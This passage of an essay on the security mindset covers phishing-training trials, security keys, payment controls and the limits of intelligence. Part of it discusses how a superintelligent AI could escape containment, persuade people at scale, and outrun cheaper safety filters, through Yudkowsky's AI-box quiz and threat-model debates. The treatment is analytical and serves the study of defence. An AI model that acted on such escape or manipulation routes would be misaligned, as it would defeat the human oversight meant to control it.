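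Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys are an extreme case. If one in fifty adversaries can read the whole disk, the chance that an adversary finds all seven keys is at least one in fifty. If finding each key were independent of finding the others, the chance would be one in ten million, which is at least 200,000 times smaller.

In Yudkowsky's other example, an amateur invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, thinking they can't all be breakable, and an intern at the NSA breaks all twenty in an afternoon. This could happen if each code replaces every letter with another letter, because all twenty together then do the same, and the result is no harder to break than a single code of that kind.

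He concludes that a defender needs one simple primary defence that is supposed to work every time, rather than several that might each work. Saltzer and Schroeder give a practical reason for simplicity. Normal use does not reveal a flaw that lets people in where they shouldn't be, because normal users don't try to get in. Somebody has to find the flaw by reading the design line by line, which is possible only if the design is small, and every extra layer adds lines to read.

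Defence in depth is useful because even an excellent primary defence can turn out to be flawed, which is why the cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers wanted to combine two schemes. Saltzer and Schroeder, crediting Needham, also recommend requiring two keys where possible, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes and armies do for nuclear weapons. They also advise minimising any mechanism that everyone depends on, a principle Bybit's three signers violated by relying on the same web page.

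Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as a fallback, provided they don't make the system harder to understand or give the adversary more to attack. Neither side would want layers that fail together, such as seven keys stored on one disk. They differ mainly over which defences to build first. A design that rules out a whole class of attacks should usually come before another weak layer. Where no such design exists, several layers with different weaknesses may be the best a defender can do.

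### Training people to spot phishing

*Phishing* means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ranum thought such training was like patching software one hole at a time, and that it would have worked by now if it were ever going to. He predicted that younger workers would start work already wary of phishing.

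He was wrong about young people but closer to the truth about training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study of 14,733 employees at a large company, in which 18- and 19-year-olds clicked on imitation phishing emails more than any other age group. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a page of advice whenever they fell for one of these emails. They clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half.

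The advice made people click more, perhaps because they took the page as a sign that somebody else was dealing with the danger. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said the company was protecting them from bad emails.

The largest recent trial had a slightly better result. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through eight months of simulated phishing emails in 2023. They randomly assigned them to four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. The trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. How recently employees had completed the hospital's compulsory annual training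 made no measurable difference.

The choice of email mattered far more than the lessons. Only 1.8 percent of people fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent fell for one about a change in vacation policy. A real attacker would send the vacation message. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of the employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who fell for the eighth email after avoiding the first seven.

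People also completed only 24 percent of the lesson sessions, and more than half the sessions lasted under ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson, which asked questions, had 19 percent lower odds of failing later than those who received one but did not finish. People who finished a lesson without questions did no better afterwards, which suggests that the interactive lessons taught something and that the difference is not only because careful people are more likely to finish.

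The trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not stolen passwords. The control group may also have learned a little from the error page. Still, its result is close to those of other randomised trials, and it is strong evidence against the idea that a few more lessons would solve the problem.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report that compulsory training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months among more than 1,300 employees in 20 European companies. Lain and colleagues had not tested compulsory training, and that difference could be important. But the emails varied from month to month, with success rates from zero to 36 percent, and the study had no untrained group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from easier emails. Ho and colleagues also cite a later study by Lain's group that found no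 benefit from making the training compulsory.

Comparing people who clicked with people who did not is misleading too, because only those who click receive the lesson. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for the others. Much of this gap arose because some people are more prone to clicking anyway. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained how to report an email, or how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, could remove most of this effect.

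*Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) calls the value of such training "hotly-debated". The randomised trials, which deserve the most weight, found effects ranging from a small benefit to a small harm.

### People as alarms

In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees clicked on 5.67 percent of the emails. Suppose an attacker emails 100 people who each have that chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9433¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Training that halved the click rate would raise the chance of no clicks to only about 6 percent. If one click is enough for the attacker, the company can't rely on all 100 people making the right choice.

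Only one person has to report an attack for the company to detect it. The company gave its employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10 percent of the reports of imitation emails came within five minutes, and 30 to 40 percent came within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That seems a little optimistic at the lower end, because if each report has a 10 percent chance of coming that fast, the chance of at least one is 57 percent with 8 reports and 93 percent with 25.

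Security staff can then delete the email from everyone's inbox, even if it uses a trick that no lesson has covered. They have to check the reports, about a third of which were wrong. This defence is also little use against an email written for one person, because no colleagues receive it and can raise the alarm. Five minutes is also long enough for somebody to type in a password.

The same experiment tested warnings at the top of suspicious emails. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, those who saw a short warning 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed one 1,289 times. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant. Warning people before they clicked therefore helped much more than teaching them afterwards. But the researchers put the warnings on their own imitation emails. In practice, a filter has to identify an email as suspicious before it can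 add a warning, and it may miss a new kind of attack.

### Security keys

Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money would do better to spend it on technical defences, such as hardware security keys. A *security key* is a small device that a person plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It contains a secret that never leaves the device. The website sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret to sign a reply that no other device could have produced.

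The data the key signs also includes the website's actual address, which the browser supplies. Suppose an employee follows a phishing link and tries to log in to a perfect copy of the company's website without noticing the wrong address. The key's reply is tied to the false address, so the real website will reject it if the thief passes it on. Lowe's repair of Needham and Schroeder's protocol, which added a name to a message, works similarly. A code sent by text message has no such protection, because the employee can type it into the false page and the thief can immediately type it into the real one.

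Ho and colleagues also recommend password managers that fill in a password only at the correct address. They are cheaper than keys but weaker, because an impatient employee can copy the password out and paste it into the fake page.

The trial in San Diego did not test security keys or password managers, so it does not show how many thefts they would have prevented. The argument for keys comes from how they work. A fair test would give keys to half the employees and count stolen accounts rather than clicks, because an employee with a key can click on the link and still have no password that would let a thief into the account, provided the website accepts nothing weaker than the key.

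That condition often fails. Employees lose their keys, and a thief may phone the help desk and claim to be one of them. Malicious code can wait until a computer's owner has logged in and then act in their name. A key can prove who is approving a payment, but not that the person understands what they are approving. Bybit's signers all used hardware devices and still approved the theft. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that keys also bring practical difficulties that need more study.

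### A treasurer and a thief

Suppose a charity's treasurer, Maria, can send any amount from its account, which holds $2 million. A thief might deceive her, bribe her, blackmail her or take over her laptop. The charity could try to prepare her for each of these, or it could limit her to sending $5,000 a day on her own. Any attack that relies on Maria's authority, including one nobody has thought of, can then take at most $5,000 a day until somebody notices. The limit has to apply to the daily total rather than to each payment, or a thief could empty the account with 400 payments of $5,000.

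Maria also becomes a less attractive target, and she can truthfully tell anyone who threatens her that she cannot send the money. But a thief can still go after whoever can raise the limit. If Maria can raise it from her laptop, the limit offers little protection against someone who controls the laptop.

Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed. Maria can confirm this through a separate channel by telephoning the supplier at the number in their original contract. Calling the number in the email would be useless, because a thief who forged the email would have put their own number in it. The engineer at Binance met a company's head by video, but the thieves had arranged the meeting, so it confirmed nothing. Calling a number Maria already had defeats a forged email, however convincing, but the call does not help if the thief works for the supplier or has taken over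 its telephone line. The rule also has to cover urgent requests from the charity's own director, or a thief will pose as the director.

For payments above $5,000, the charity can require a second approver, such as its chair. If Maria and the chair would each approve 10 percent of fraudulent requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent will get through. If the chair approves whatever Maria has approved, 10 percent will still get through. Both may also become less careful because they expect the other to catch any problem. If each came to approve 30 percent of fraudulent requests, 9 percent would get through even if their mistakes were independent, almost as many as when Maria was the only approver.

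The chair should therefore look at the original request on a different computer and call the supplier separately. This takes time, and it does not stop a thief who corrupts both signatories or deceives them in the same way. The charity also cannot make large payments while the chair is on holiday. It could name a deputy and accept any two of the three signatures, but a thief could then succeed by corrupting or deceiving any two of the three people.

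## What can be known in advance about an adversary more capable than the defender?

Maria's daily limit would hold against a thief far cleverer than anyone at the charity, as long as the thief could not change it. Many other precautions depend on guessing what the adversary might think of, which is hard when the adversary thinks better than you do. But a weaker chess player can still predict something about a stronger one.

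Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* describes a chess game between former world champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only pick the one that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his prediction about who will win.

A defender cannot learn to predict every move of a more capable adversary by trying harder. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not always predict its moves unaided, though they knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty* calls this "Vingean unpredictability", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write a story about a human with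 artificially increased intelligence, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and each turn you give each of its 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance. Your chance of predicting ten moves in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion, yet you may be 99 percent sure that you will lose. Now suppose you play RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random with the probabilities you gave. Your forecast for any single move is the same for both programs, but you expect to beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably has an advantage you missed. A defender who sees a capable adversary do something apparently pointless should likewise look for a purpose behind it.

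### From chess to the world

*Belief in Intelligence* also describes a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but confidently predicts arriving at the airport, even without knowing where in the city the drive begins. The visitor predicts this because they believe the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

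Any of these beliefs may be wrong about an adversary. A defender often does not know what the adversary wants. *Vingean uncertainty* partly answers this problem with the example of an alien machine. People who found superconducting cables in it could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. Similarly, an adversary with almost any goal may want money or passwords. Skill at planning may also not carry over from one activity to another, as with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Even a brilliant thief who has never seen a bank's payment system has to learn how it works before robbing it.

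Chess players also start with the same pieces, but equal resources aren't guaranteed outside chess. Kasparov could not beat a beginner if he had only his king, since a lone king can't give checkmate. The friend cannot get the visitor to the airport in time if the flight leaves in five minutes. Even a much more capable side can't win if no way to win is available. The argument from chess therefore gives a defender good reason to expect surprises, but a much weaker reason to expect defeat.

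### Plans the defender would not recognise

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the physical room, because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. An agent is more likely to be uncontainable in a rich domain than in a small one such as tic-tac-toe.

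An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than the defender. A program that is worse than people at a task overall may still find an option nobody expected, because it searches possibilities that people rarely consider. Being surprised by an adversary is therefore only weak evidence that it is more capable.

In *strong* cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the defender does not know, so the defender could read the agent's plan and still not see why it works. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over the surfaces inside, but a sketch of an air conditioner would puzzle them. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature wouldn't see why this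 cools the house.

Reviewing plans is more likely to expose an attack that the defender merely failed to imagine than one that depends on a mechanism the defender doesn't know about. A bank employee who finds thieves' notes for the first kind of fraud will probably understand them and raise the alarm, but may read notes for the second kind and throw them away.

The air conditioner is better evidence about knowledge than about intelligence, though. Between the eleventh century and the twentieth, many people did experiments and wrote down the results. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton's crucial advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. The air conditioner example does not show how far a cleverer mind could get with only the knowledge we have now.

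### The power light

Yudkowsky later wrote an imaginary quiz show about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do. The contestants are a sceptic and a computer security veteran. The first question is whether a superintelligence could discover a device's secret key by filming its power light.

The sceptic says the attack obviously couldn't work, because any flicker would be too faint for a camera to detect and too fast for one that takes 60 pictures a second. The old hand gives it a 10 percent chance of working on a randomly chosen device. The host then reveals that human researchers have already done it.

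*Video-Based Cryptanalysis* (Nassi, Iluz and colleagues, 2023) describes how a processor's calculations can affect the brightness of a device's power light. The processor draws slightly more or less power depending on what it is calculating. In many devices, the light connects directly to the same power supply, with nothing to smooth out the changes, so its brightness varies too slightly for people to see.

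The researchers overcame the camera's low speed by using its *rolling shutter*, which records each picture row by row instead of all at once. They zoomed in until the light filled the whole picture, so that each row measured the light's brightness separately. That raised the rate from 60 measurements a second to about 60,000. But in a test with a light that flickered at a known speed, a Samsung phone spent 9.75 milliseconds scanning each picture and then recorded nothing for almost 7 milliseconds.

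The measurements showed when each cryptographic operation began and ended. Known flaws in the devices' software let an attacker work out the key from these timings. The researchers recovered a 256-bit key from a smart card by filming the light on its reader with a hijacked security camera 16 metres away. They also recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8 by using an iPhone to film the power light of speakers plugged into the USB hub that was charging the Galaxy.

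Ben-Gurion University's *Hackers can steal cryptographic keys by video-recording power LEDs 60 feet away*, a reposted news report, explains that the card attack required the card to keep signing messages for 65 minutes while the camera recorded, and that the room had to be dark at the camera's greatest distance. A card at a security checkpoint spends only moments in the reader. The phone attack targeted SIKE, an encryption method that other researchers had already broken with an ordinary computer, and Samsung said its devices did not use SIKE. Schneier on Security's *Power LED Side-Channel Attack* (2023) praises the work but says key theft by this method is unlikely soon.

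Yudkowsky mentions that the device has to use its key for about an hour, but he wrongly says that an attacker can stop the camera from scanning and take millions of measurements a second. The real attack depends on the scanning and takes measurements much more slowly.

In their FAQ, Nassi and colleagues say the original flaw was in the cryptographic software, not the lights. They recommend installing the latest version of the software but warn that it may have undiscovered flaws. Covering the card reader's light with tape would have stopped that attack, but tape on the phone would not have helped, because the phone's key leaked through the light on the speakers.

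### What follows from one surprising attack

The sceptic in the quiz gave two definite reasons why the attack was impossible, and both were wrong. They described only the ways of using a camera that the sceptic had thought of, though they sounded like facts about cameras. This is good evidence against treating "I can't see how anyone could do that" as a reason to feel safe.

Yudkowsky's example is poor evidence that any other strange feat is possible, because he chose it knowing that it had worked. Suppose people have proposed 1,000 bizarre attacks and 50 of them work. A writer who takes five examples from those 50 can make bizarre attacks look almost certain to succeed, though 95 percent of them fail. A fairer test would be to choose the proposals first, ask sceptics and security experts how likely each one is to work, and only then find out which ones did.

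Researchers have also demonstrated answers to two of Yudkowsky's other questions. One concerns a computer with a machine-checked proof that its program never writes to a certain part of memory. The program could still change that memory through an attack called Rowhammer, in which it accesses neighbouring memory cells so rapidly that it disturbs the protected cells and changes what they store. The other concerns a computer with no wifi, speakers or lights. Researchers have made such a computer transmit radio signals on mobile phone frequencies by controlling how it uses its memory, although they needed a hacked phone nearby to receive them.

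Yudkowsky thinks even a superintelligence would have limits. When the host asks about travelling much faster than light, the correct answer is no. Yudkowsky reasons partly that if such travel were possible, aliens would probably have spread everywhere before the Sun formed. Several readers found this unconvincing because life might be extremely rare, or a faster-than-light drive might work between stars but not between galaxies. One reader called the answer the odd one out because the others described things that had actually happened. These objections do not affect the simpler argument that known physics forbids such travel.

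The quiz ends with persuasion and the AI-box games. Another reader thought these did not belong beside Rowhammer, because the Rowhammer researchers had shown their attack working, while Yudkowsky had never released a transcript of his games. The criticism is fair, since outsiders can repeat the Rowhammer attack and find its limits but cannot test the games that way without seeing the conversations.

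### Where more intelligence stops helping

A sceptic can accept all the demonstrated attacks and still think that intelligence has severe limits. For example, no chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with chemical reactions, because these rearrange electrons and leave atomic nuclei unchanged.

Missing information can be just as limiting. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If the uncertainty starts at δ and the disks have size D, prediction fails after about

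n = log(D/δ) / log 5

bounces. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, so for disks of 2.5 centimetres, n is about 12. Even someone who could somehow measure the ball's position 125 times more precisely would gain only three more bounces.

Some information also takes time to collect. For example, even a very capable designer can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes slow experiments and missing data among the limits on even a very intelligent AI.

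Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy, because the world is too chaotic for plans that depend on many moves and countermoves. They cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and future doctors about 1.2, yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. They take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on raw intelligence. The scores cover only humans, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

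They also doubt that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, since it does little to help a person talk a dog into giving up a bone. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuasion or forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will.

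### The case against relying on those limits

The dog example shows that argument does not work on dogs, but not that a dog can keep its bone from a determined human. Owners often get bones away from dogs by offering meat in exchange or waiting until the dog falls asleep. Yudkowsky's old hand objects to the sceptic's confidence on similar grounds. A person who is proud of never giving in might conclude that it is safe to keep talking to the AI for as long as they like, and the AI may only need them to believe that.

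Small advantages can also add up over many attempts. A commenter in an online debate guessed that a person has a 10 percent chance of persuading a stranger to do something, and that even unlimited intelligence would raise this only to 20 percent. If that is right and one success is enough, an ordinary persuader who approaches 20 people independently has an 88 percent chance of succeeding with at least one. A superintelligence has a 67 percent chance after five people and 99 percent after 20. In a discussion of *against intelligence*, another commenter points out that a superintelligence with an internet connection could hold millions of personalised phone conversations at once. In that case, the number of people it can reach matters more than how persuasive it is with each one.

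Chaos mainly defeats plans that have to work without correction, so it protects a defender less than the pinball example might suggest. The friend driving to the airport cannot predict the traffic half an hour ahead, but he still arrives because he can change his route when he sees a jam. An adversary who can watch and react likewise needs to predict only the next step.

The need for experiments also slows some adversaries more than others. Nobody can hurry a two-year drug trial, but an attacker with a copy of a program can test it millions of times in private. Barak and Edelman argue that AI will not take control of the world, but they expect it to surpass people at hacking, which consists of short tasks with results that are easy to check. Their argument therefore gives someone defending a computer little reason to feel safe.

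In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might need to be far better than humans in only one or two ways to be dangerous. Throughout history, they write, groups of people have exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. This makes an average of many abilities a poor guide to danger, because a low average can hide great skill in one area.

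Barak and Edelman's best reply is that the defenders will have AI too. They imagine an AI with long-term plans competing against humans who use AI tools, and they suggested that such tools could help people build software with proven security. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries are a substantial step towards this. But a defender may want to check a powerful AI with a smaller and cheaper one, and that has limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block every harmful request while letting harmless ones through.

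### What a defender can rely on

A smart card with no power does not sign anything. This is a physical limit, so an adversary who films an unpowered card for a year will learn nothing about its key from the video, however intelligent they are. By contrast, the belief that nobody could read a key from a power light was a guess about how clever attackers could be, and it was wrong.

Rowhammer shows why defenders have to be careful about which assumptions they treat as physical laws. Engineers normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. That assumption simplifies the chip's actual behavior, and Rowhammer broke it without breaking any physical law. The rule that chemical reactions cannot turn lead into gold is much safer to rely on, because it does not depend on how well a particular device is built.

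Limits on information can be equally firm. Suppose a door has a random six-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong guesses. A burglar and a superintelligence would each have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it by guessing. Greater intelligence helps only if the code was not really random, if it has leaked, or if there is another way in. Likewise, a superintelligence using the museum's eight buttons would have no more options than the expert had.

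Limits on access work against a cleverer adversary for the same reason. Once a thief has used up Maria's daily limit, they can get nothing more from her that day, however persuasive they are, though they may target the bank instead.

Each of these limits holds only under certain conditions, and a capable adversary will look for a condition that fails. But the defender can at least investigate those conditions. The charity can ask its bank who can raise Maria's limit, and then ask for a two-day delay before any increase takes effect. It has no comparable way to find out how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

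## When does assuming a searching adversary do more harm than good?

If the bank waits two days before raising Maria's limit, a thief has to wait, but so does the charity when it needs to send tents after an earthquake. The delay may well be worth it. But anyone who assumes a searching adversary can always think of a reason for one more precaution, and critics of the security mindset ask when the precautions should stop.

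### The fifteen-year password

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without any trouble. Many security advisers would have called it unsafe. Would those fifteen years have proved them wrong?

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why the advisers' claim can't be proved wrong. If they claim that a thief will guess the password, one such theft would prove them right. But they haven't said when it will happen, so a year without a theft doesn't prove them wrong, because the theft could still happen later.

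Suppose Y is the set of passwords that nobody will ever guess. We learn that a password is not in Y when somebody guesses it, but we can never observe that a password is in Y, because somebody might still guess it later. An adviser who calls eight characters *necessary* is claiming that every password in Y has at least eight. To refute this, Herley would have to produce a shorter password that is definitely in Y, and no observation can give him one. The claim that eight characters are *sufficient* can be refuted by a single correct guess of a password at least that long.

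New attacks can therefore add precautions to the list, but on this argument no observation can remove one. Herley compares the process to a ratchet. If advisers add a useless precaution by mistake, they will never find out, so the mistakes accumulate.

Advisers could make the more modest claim that a precaution improves security, and test it by comparing people who use it with people who don't. But if both groups fare equally well, the advisers could still reasonably defend the claim in several ways. The precaution may help only in an emergency that hasn't happened yet, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route, and would switch to the one the precaution blocks if somebody closed the easier one. Or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year and the precaution halves that rate, a trial would need about 47 million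 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference within a year.

The list can even become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a theft at one shop from affecting the others, but Herley cites a calculation of how much someone with 100 accounts would have to remember. If each password has 40 random bits, the passwords come to 4,000 bits. Remembering which password belongs to which account takes another 525 bits, because there are about 2⁵²⁵ ways to match them. Remembering all 4,525 bits is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

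People also cannot easily tell which precautions to skip. Herley mentions a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice mattered most for ordinary users. Many users respond to the long list of advice by ignoring it.

### Taking a precaution off the list

At least two password precautions have since been dropped. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid the services they cover from requiring regular password changes or a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, analyses of stolen passwords showed that rules about mixing characters helped less than expected.

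Nobody had proved these rules unnecessary in Herley's sense, but it was enough to show that a rule did little good and caused a lot of trouble. The ratchet can therefore be reversed without such proof, though this happened slowly. Herley (2017), in *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, complains that people took decades to discover that much of the password advice was wrong.

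NIST also tightened some rules. A password that is a user's only protection must now have at least 15 characters, so Herley's six letters would be too short. Services must let people use password managers, which can store 100 different passwords so that nobody has to memorise 4,525 bits. Services must still force a change when there is evidence that somebody has stolen a password.

That last rule resembles Herley's remedy, which is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, an adviser could predict that after a shop leaks its customers' passwords, those who reused their password elsewhere will lose more of their other accounts within a year than those who did not. If both groups lose equally many, the adviser was wrong. Herley warns against conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because if no attack happens, the adviser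 can say the attacker was not motivated enough.

### "It will find some way"

People who worry about very capable AI often say that it would find some way out of any box. This claim is unfalsifiable in the same sense as the claim that a thief will guess Herley's password, because it doesn't specify when or how the AI would escape. If the AI stays in the box for a year, it may be waiting, and if its owners block ten routes, it may find another.

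Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They compare a friendly AI to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. They think it implausible, without specific evidence, that the colleague is planning to poison everyone or that today's AI systems are hiding hostile motives.

An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. For example, a thief might guess the six letters next week. An escape would refute the opposite claim, that the box will hold, but by then it might be too late to use the lesson. One reader of the essay replied that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about them have to rest partly on logic.

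There are two ways to make the claim checkable. The modest version is that the owners have not shown that the AI can't get out. They can answer with an argument that it can't, just as a computer can check every tic-tac-toe position to show that neither player can force a win. A bolder version, which could easily turn out to be wrong, is a prediction that a particular AI with particular tools will escape from a particular test system at least once in 100 day-long attempts.

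In the interview, Herley suggests asking people what evidence would convince them they were mistaken. This question is equally fair for Yudkowsky and Soares and for developers who expect to fix each problem as it appears. Those developers should be able to say which problem would make them stop.

### Nightmare scenarios

At a security conference, a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. They described attacks on the power grid and the financial system, but Schneier, whose essay two years earlier had popularised the security mindset, said, "My nightmare scenario is that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios."

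In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. This counts an action's dangers but not its benefits. It assumes that anyone proposing an action must first prove that disaster is impossible. It also gives the most weight to what people know least about, because ignorance leaves the most room for imagination.

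His best objection is that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument, so people can use it to defend whichever decision they already preferred. When a volcano in Iceland filled the sky with ash, letting planes fly might have killed their passengers, but grounding them might have killed patients waiting for transplant organs.

The security mindset does not have to involve assuming that an attack is certain or imagining the most terrifying one. The homeowner who moved the jewellery to a bank vault only asked what its safety depended on and found a cheap way to depend on less. If the vault had cost more than the jewellery, the same owner could have kept the jewellery at home and accepted the risk. In practice, though, people easily slip from asking what they are assuming to demanding proof that an attack can't happen.

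Schneier thinks that people who propose a change should have to justify it. Under this rule, security officials would have to justify a new search at airports, and a company would have to justify building a new and much more powerful AI. The rule therefore does not always favour the less cautious side.

### Mossad or not Mossad

A precaution can also be a waste because the adversary it guards against has no interest in you. *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) mocks security people for treating almost every activity as unsafe. Its best-known passage, which Schneier's blog reprinted in *Mickens on Security* (2015), divides adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. Mickens says a good password and some care with strange emails will probably be enough against everyone else. He thinks nothing will help against Mossad, and jokes that it would replace your phone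 with a phone-shaped piece of uranium if encryption got in its way.

This is comedy, but the advice is sensible for most people. A retired teacher who spends a weekend protecting her computer from foreign spies could have used the time to install updates and back up her photographs.

Several of the blog's readers objected to having only two categories. One pointed out that encryption can stop an agency from reading everybody's messages, even if it can't protect a person the agency has singled out. The agency then has to spend money on each target, so it will target fewer people. Another expected former spies to sell their techniques to criminals, and companies to become targets because of the data they hold or the products they supply. A third noted that even the best-funded agencies can fail, since Osama bin Laden had survived for years as the most wanted man in the world.

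The second reader's prediction has held up well. Binance is a business, not a government, but the FBI blamed a North Korean group for the October 2026 theft. Some defences also work about equally well against both of Mickens's categories. A security key won't log in to a fake website, whether a teenager or a spy built the site. But Mickens is right that defenders should first work out who is likely to attack them. An adversary who can do anything is no use in a threat model, because no design would work better than another against them.

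### Fraud worth tolerating

Payment firms usually know who is attacking them and could stop more fraud than they do. An online shop can often charge a card using only the numbers printed on it, which a thief can copy. Checking every buyer's identity thoroughly would prevent many thefts but also drive away honest customers.

Suppose a firm handles 10 million payments of $50 each month and earns 50 cents on each. It can choose among four levels of checks, with these invented monthly costs:

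| Checks | Losses to fraud | Cost of the checks | Fees lost by refusing honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |
| Light (refuse 1% of honest payments) | $500,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| Strict (refuse 6%) | $100,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Extreme (refuse 25%) | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $3,260,000 |

The firm does best with light checks, although thieves then take half a million dollars a month. Extreme checks nearly eliminate fraud but cost more than having no checks. These numbers could change, because thieves may move to the firm if its competitors become stricter.

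This reasoning depends on the losses being small and separate. Suppose the firm also has a flaw in its central system, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that a thief will use it to take the firm's entire reserve of $60 million. The average loss is $600,000 a month, only slightly more than the fraud the firm has decided to accept. But the firm can cover the card fraud from its monthly fees, while the theft would bankrupt it, and there is a 45 percent chance that the theft will happen within five years.

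The same firm can therefore sensibly tolerate fraud on individual payments while accepting no weakness in the system that controls its reserves. PayPal's founders did not foresee how much trouble fraud would cause, and the company survived largely because it became very good at catching it. It could learn this way because it could afford each theft and see it in its accounts.

### A separate skill or more paranoia?

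A company should look for people who have the security mindset if it is a rare talent, but could train its existing staff if it is ordinary paranoia with more practice. Yudkowsky treats the mindset and ordinary paranoia as different in kind, and Schneier suspects that the mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. Sceptics reply that security is mostly a large collection of known mistakes and rules of thumb, and that anyone can get better at spotting the mistakes.

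The interview studies fit either view. Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed 21 security professionals and found three parts to their thinking: *monitoring* for anything odd, *investigating* whether it reveals a flaw, and *evaluating* whether the flaw matters. These parts develop in different ways, which suggests that the mindset is a set of habits more than a single talent. But the researchers chose people who already strongly believed they had the mindset, and didn't compare them with other engineers, so we can't tell whether other engineers think differently.

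The professionals spoke mostly positively about the mindset, but they also described costs that earlier writing on the subject had left out: strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. Someone who is good at noticing inconsistencies in a colleague's story may find it hard to stop doing so at home.

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of professional hackers, cites earlier research that found hackers to be curious, highly motivated and comfortable with ambiguity. Many good scientists could be described the same way. *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (2021) asked computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, about hackers and their own programming. Such interviews can show what students believe about security, but not whether those beliefs make their programs safer.

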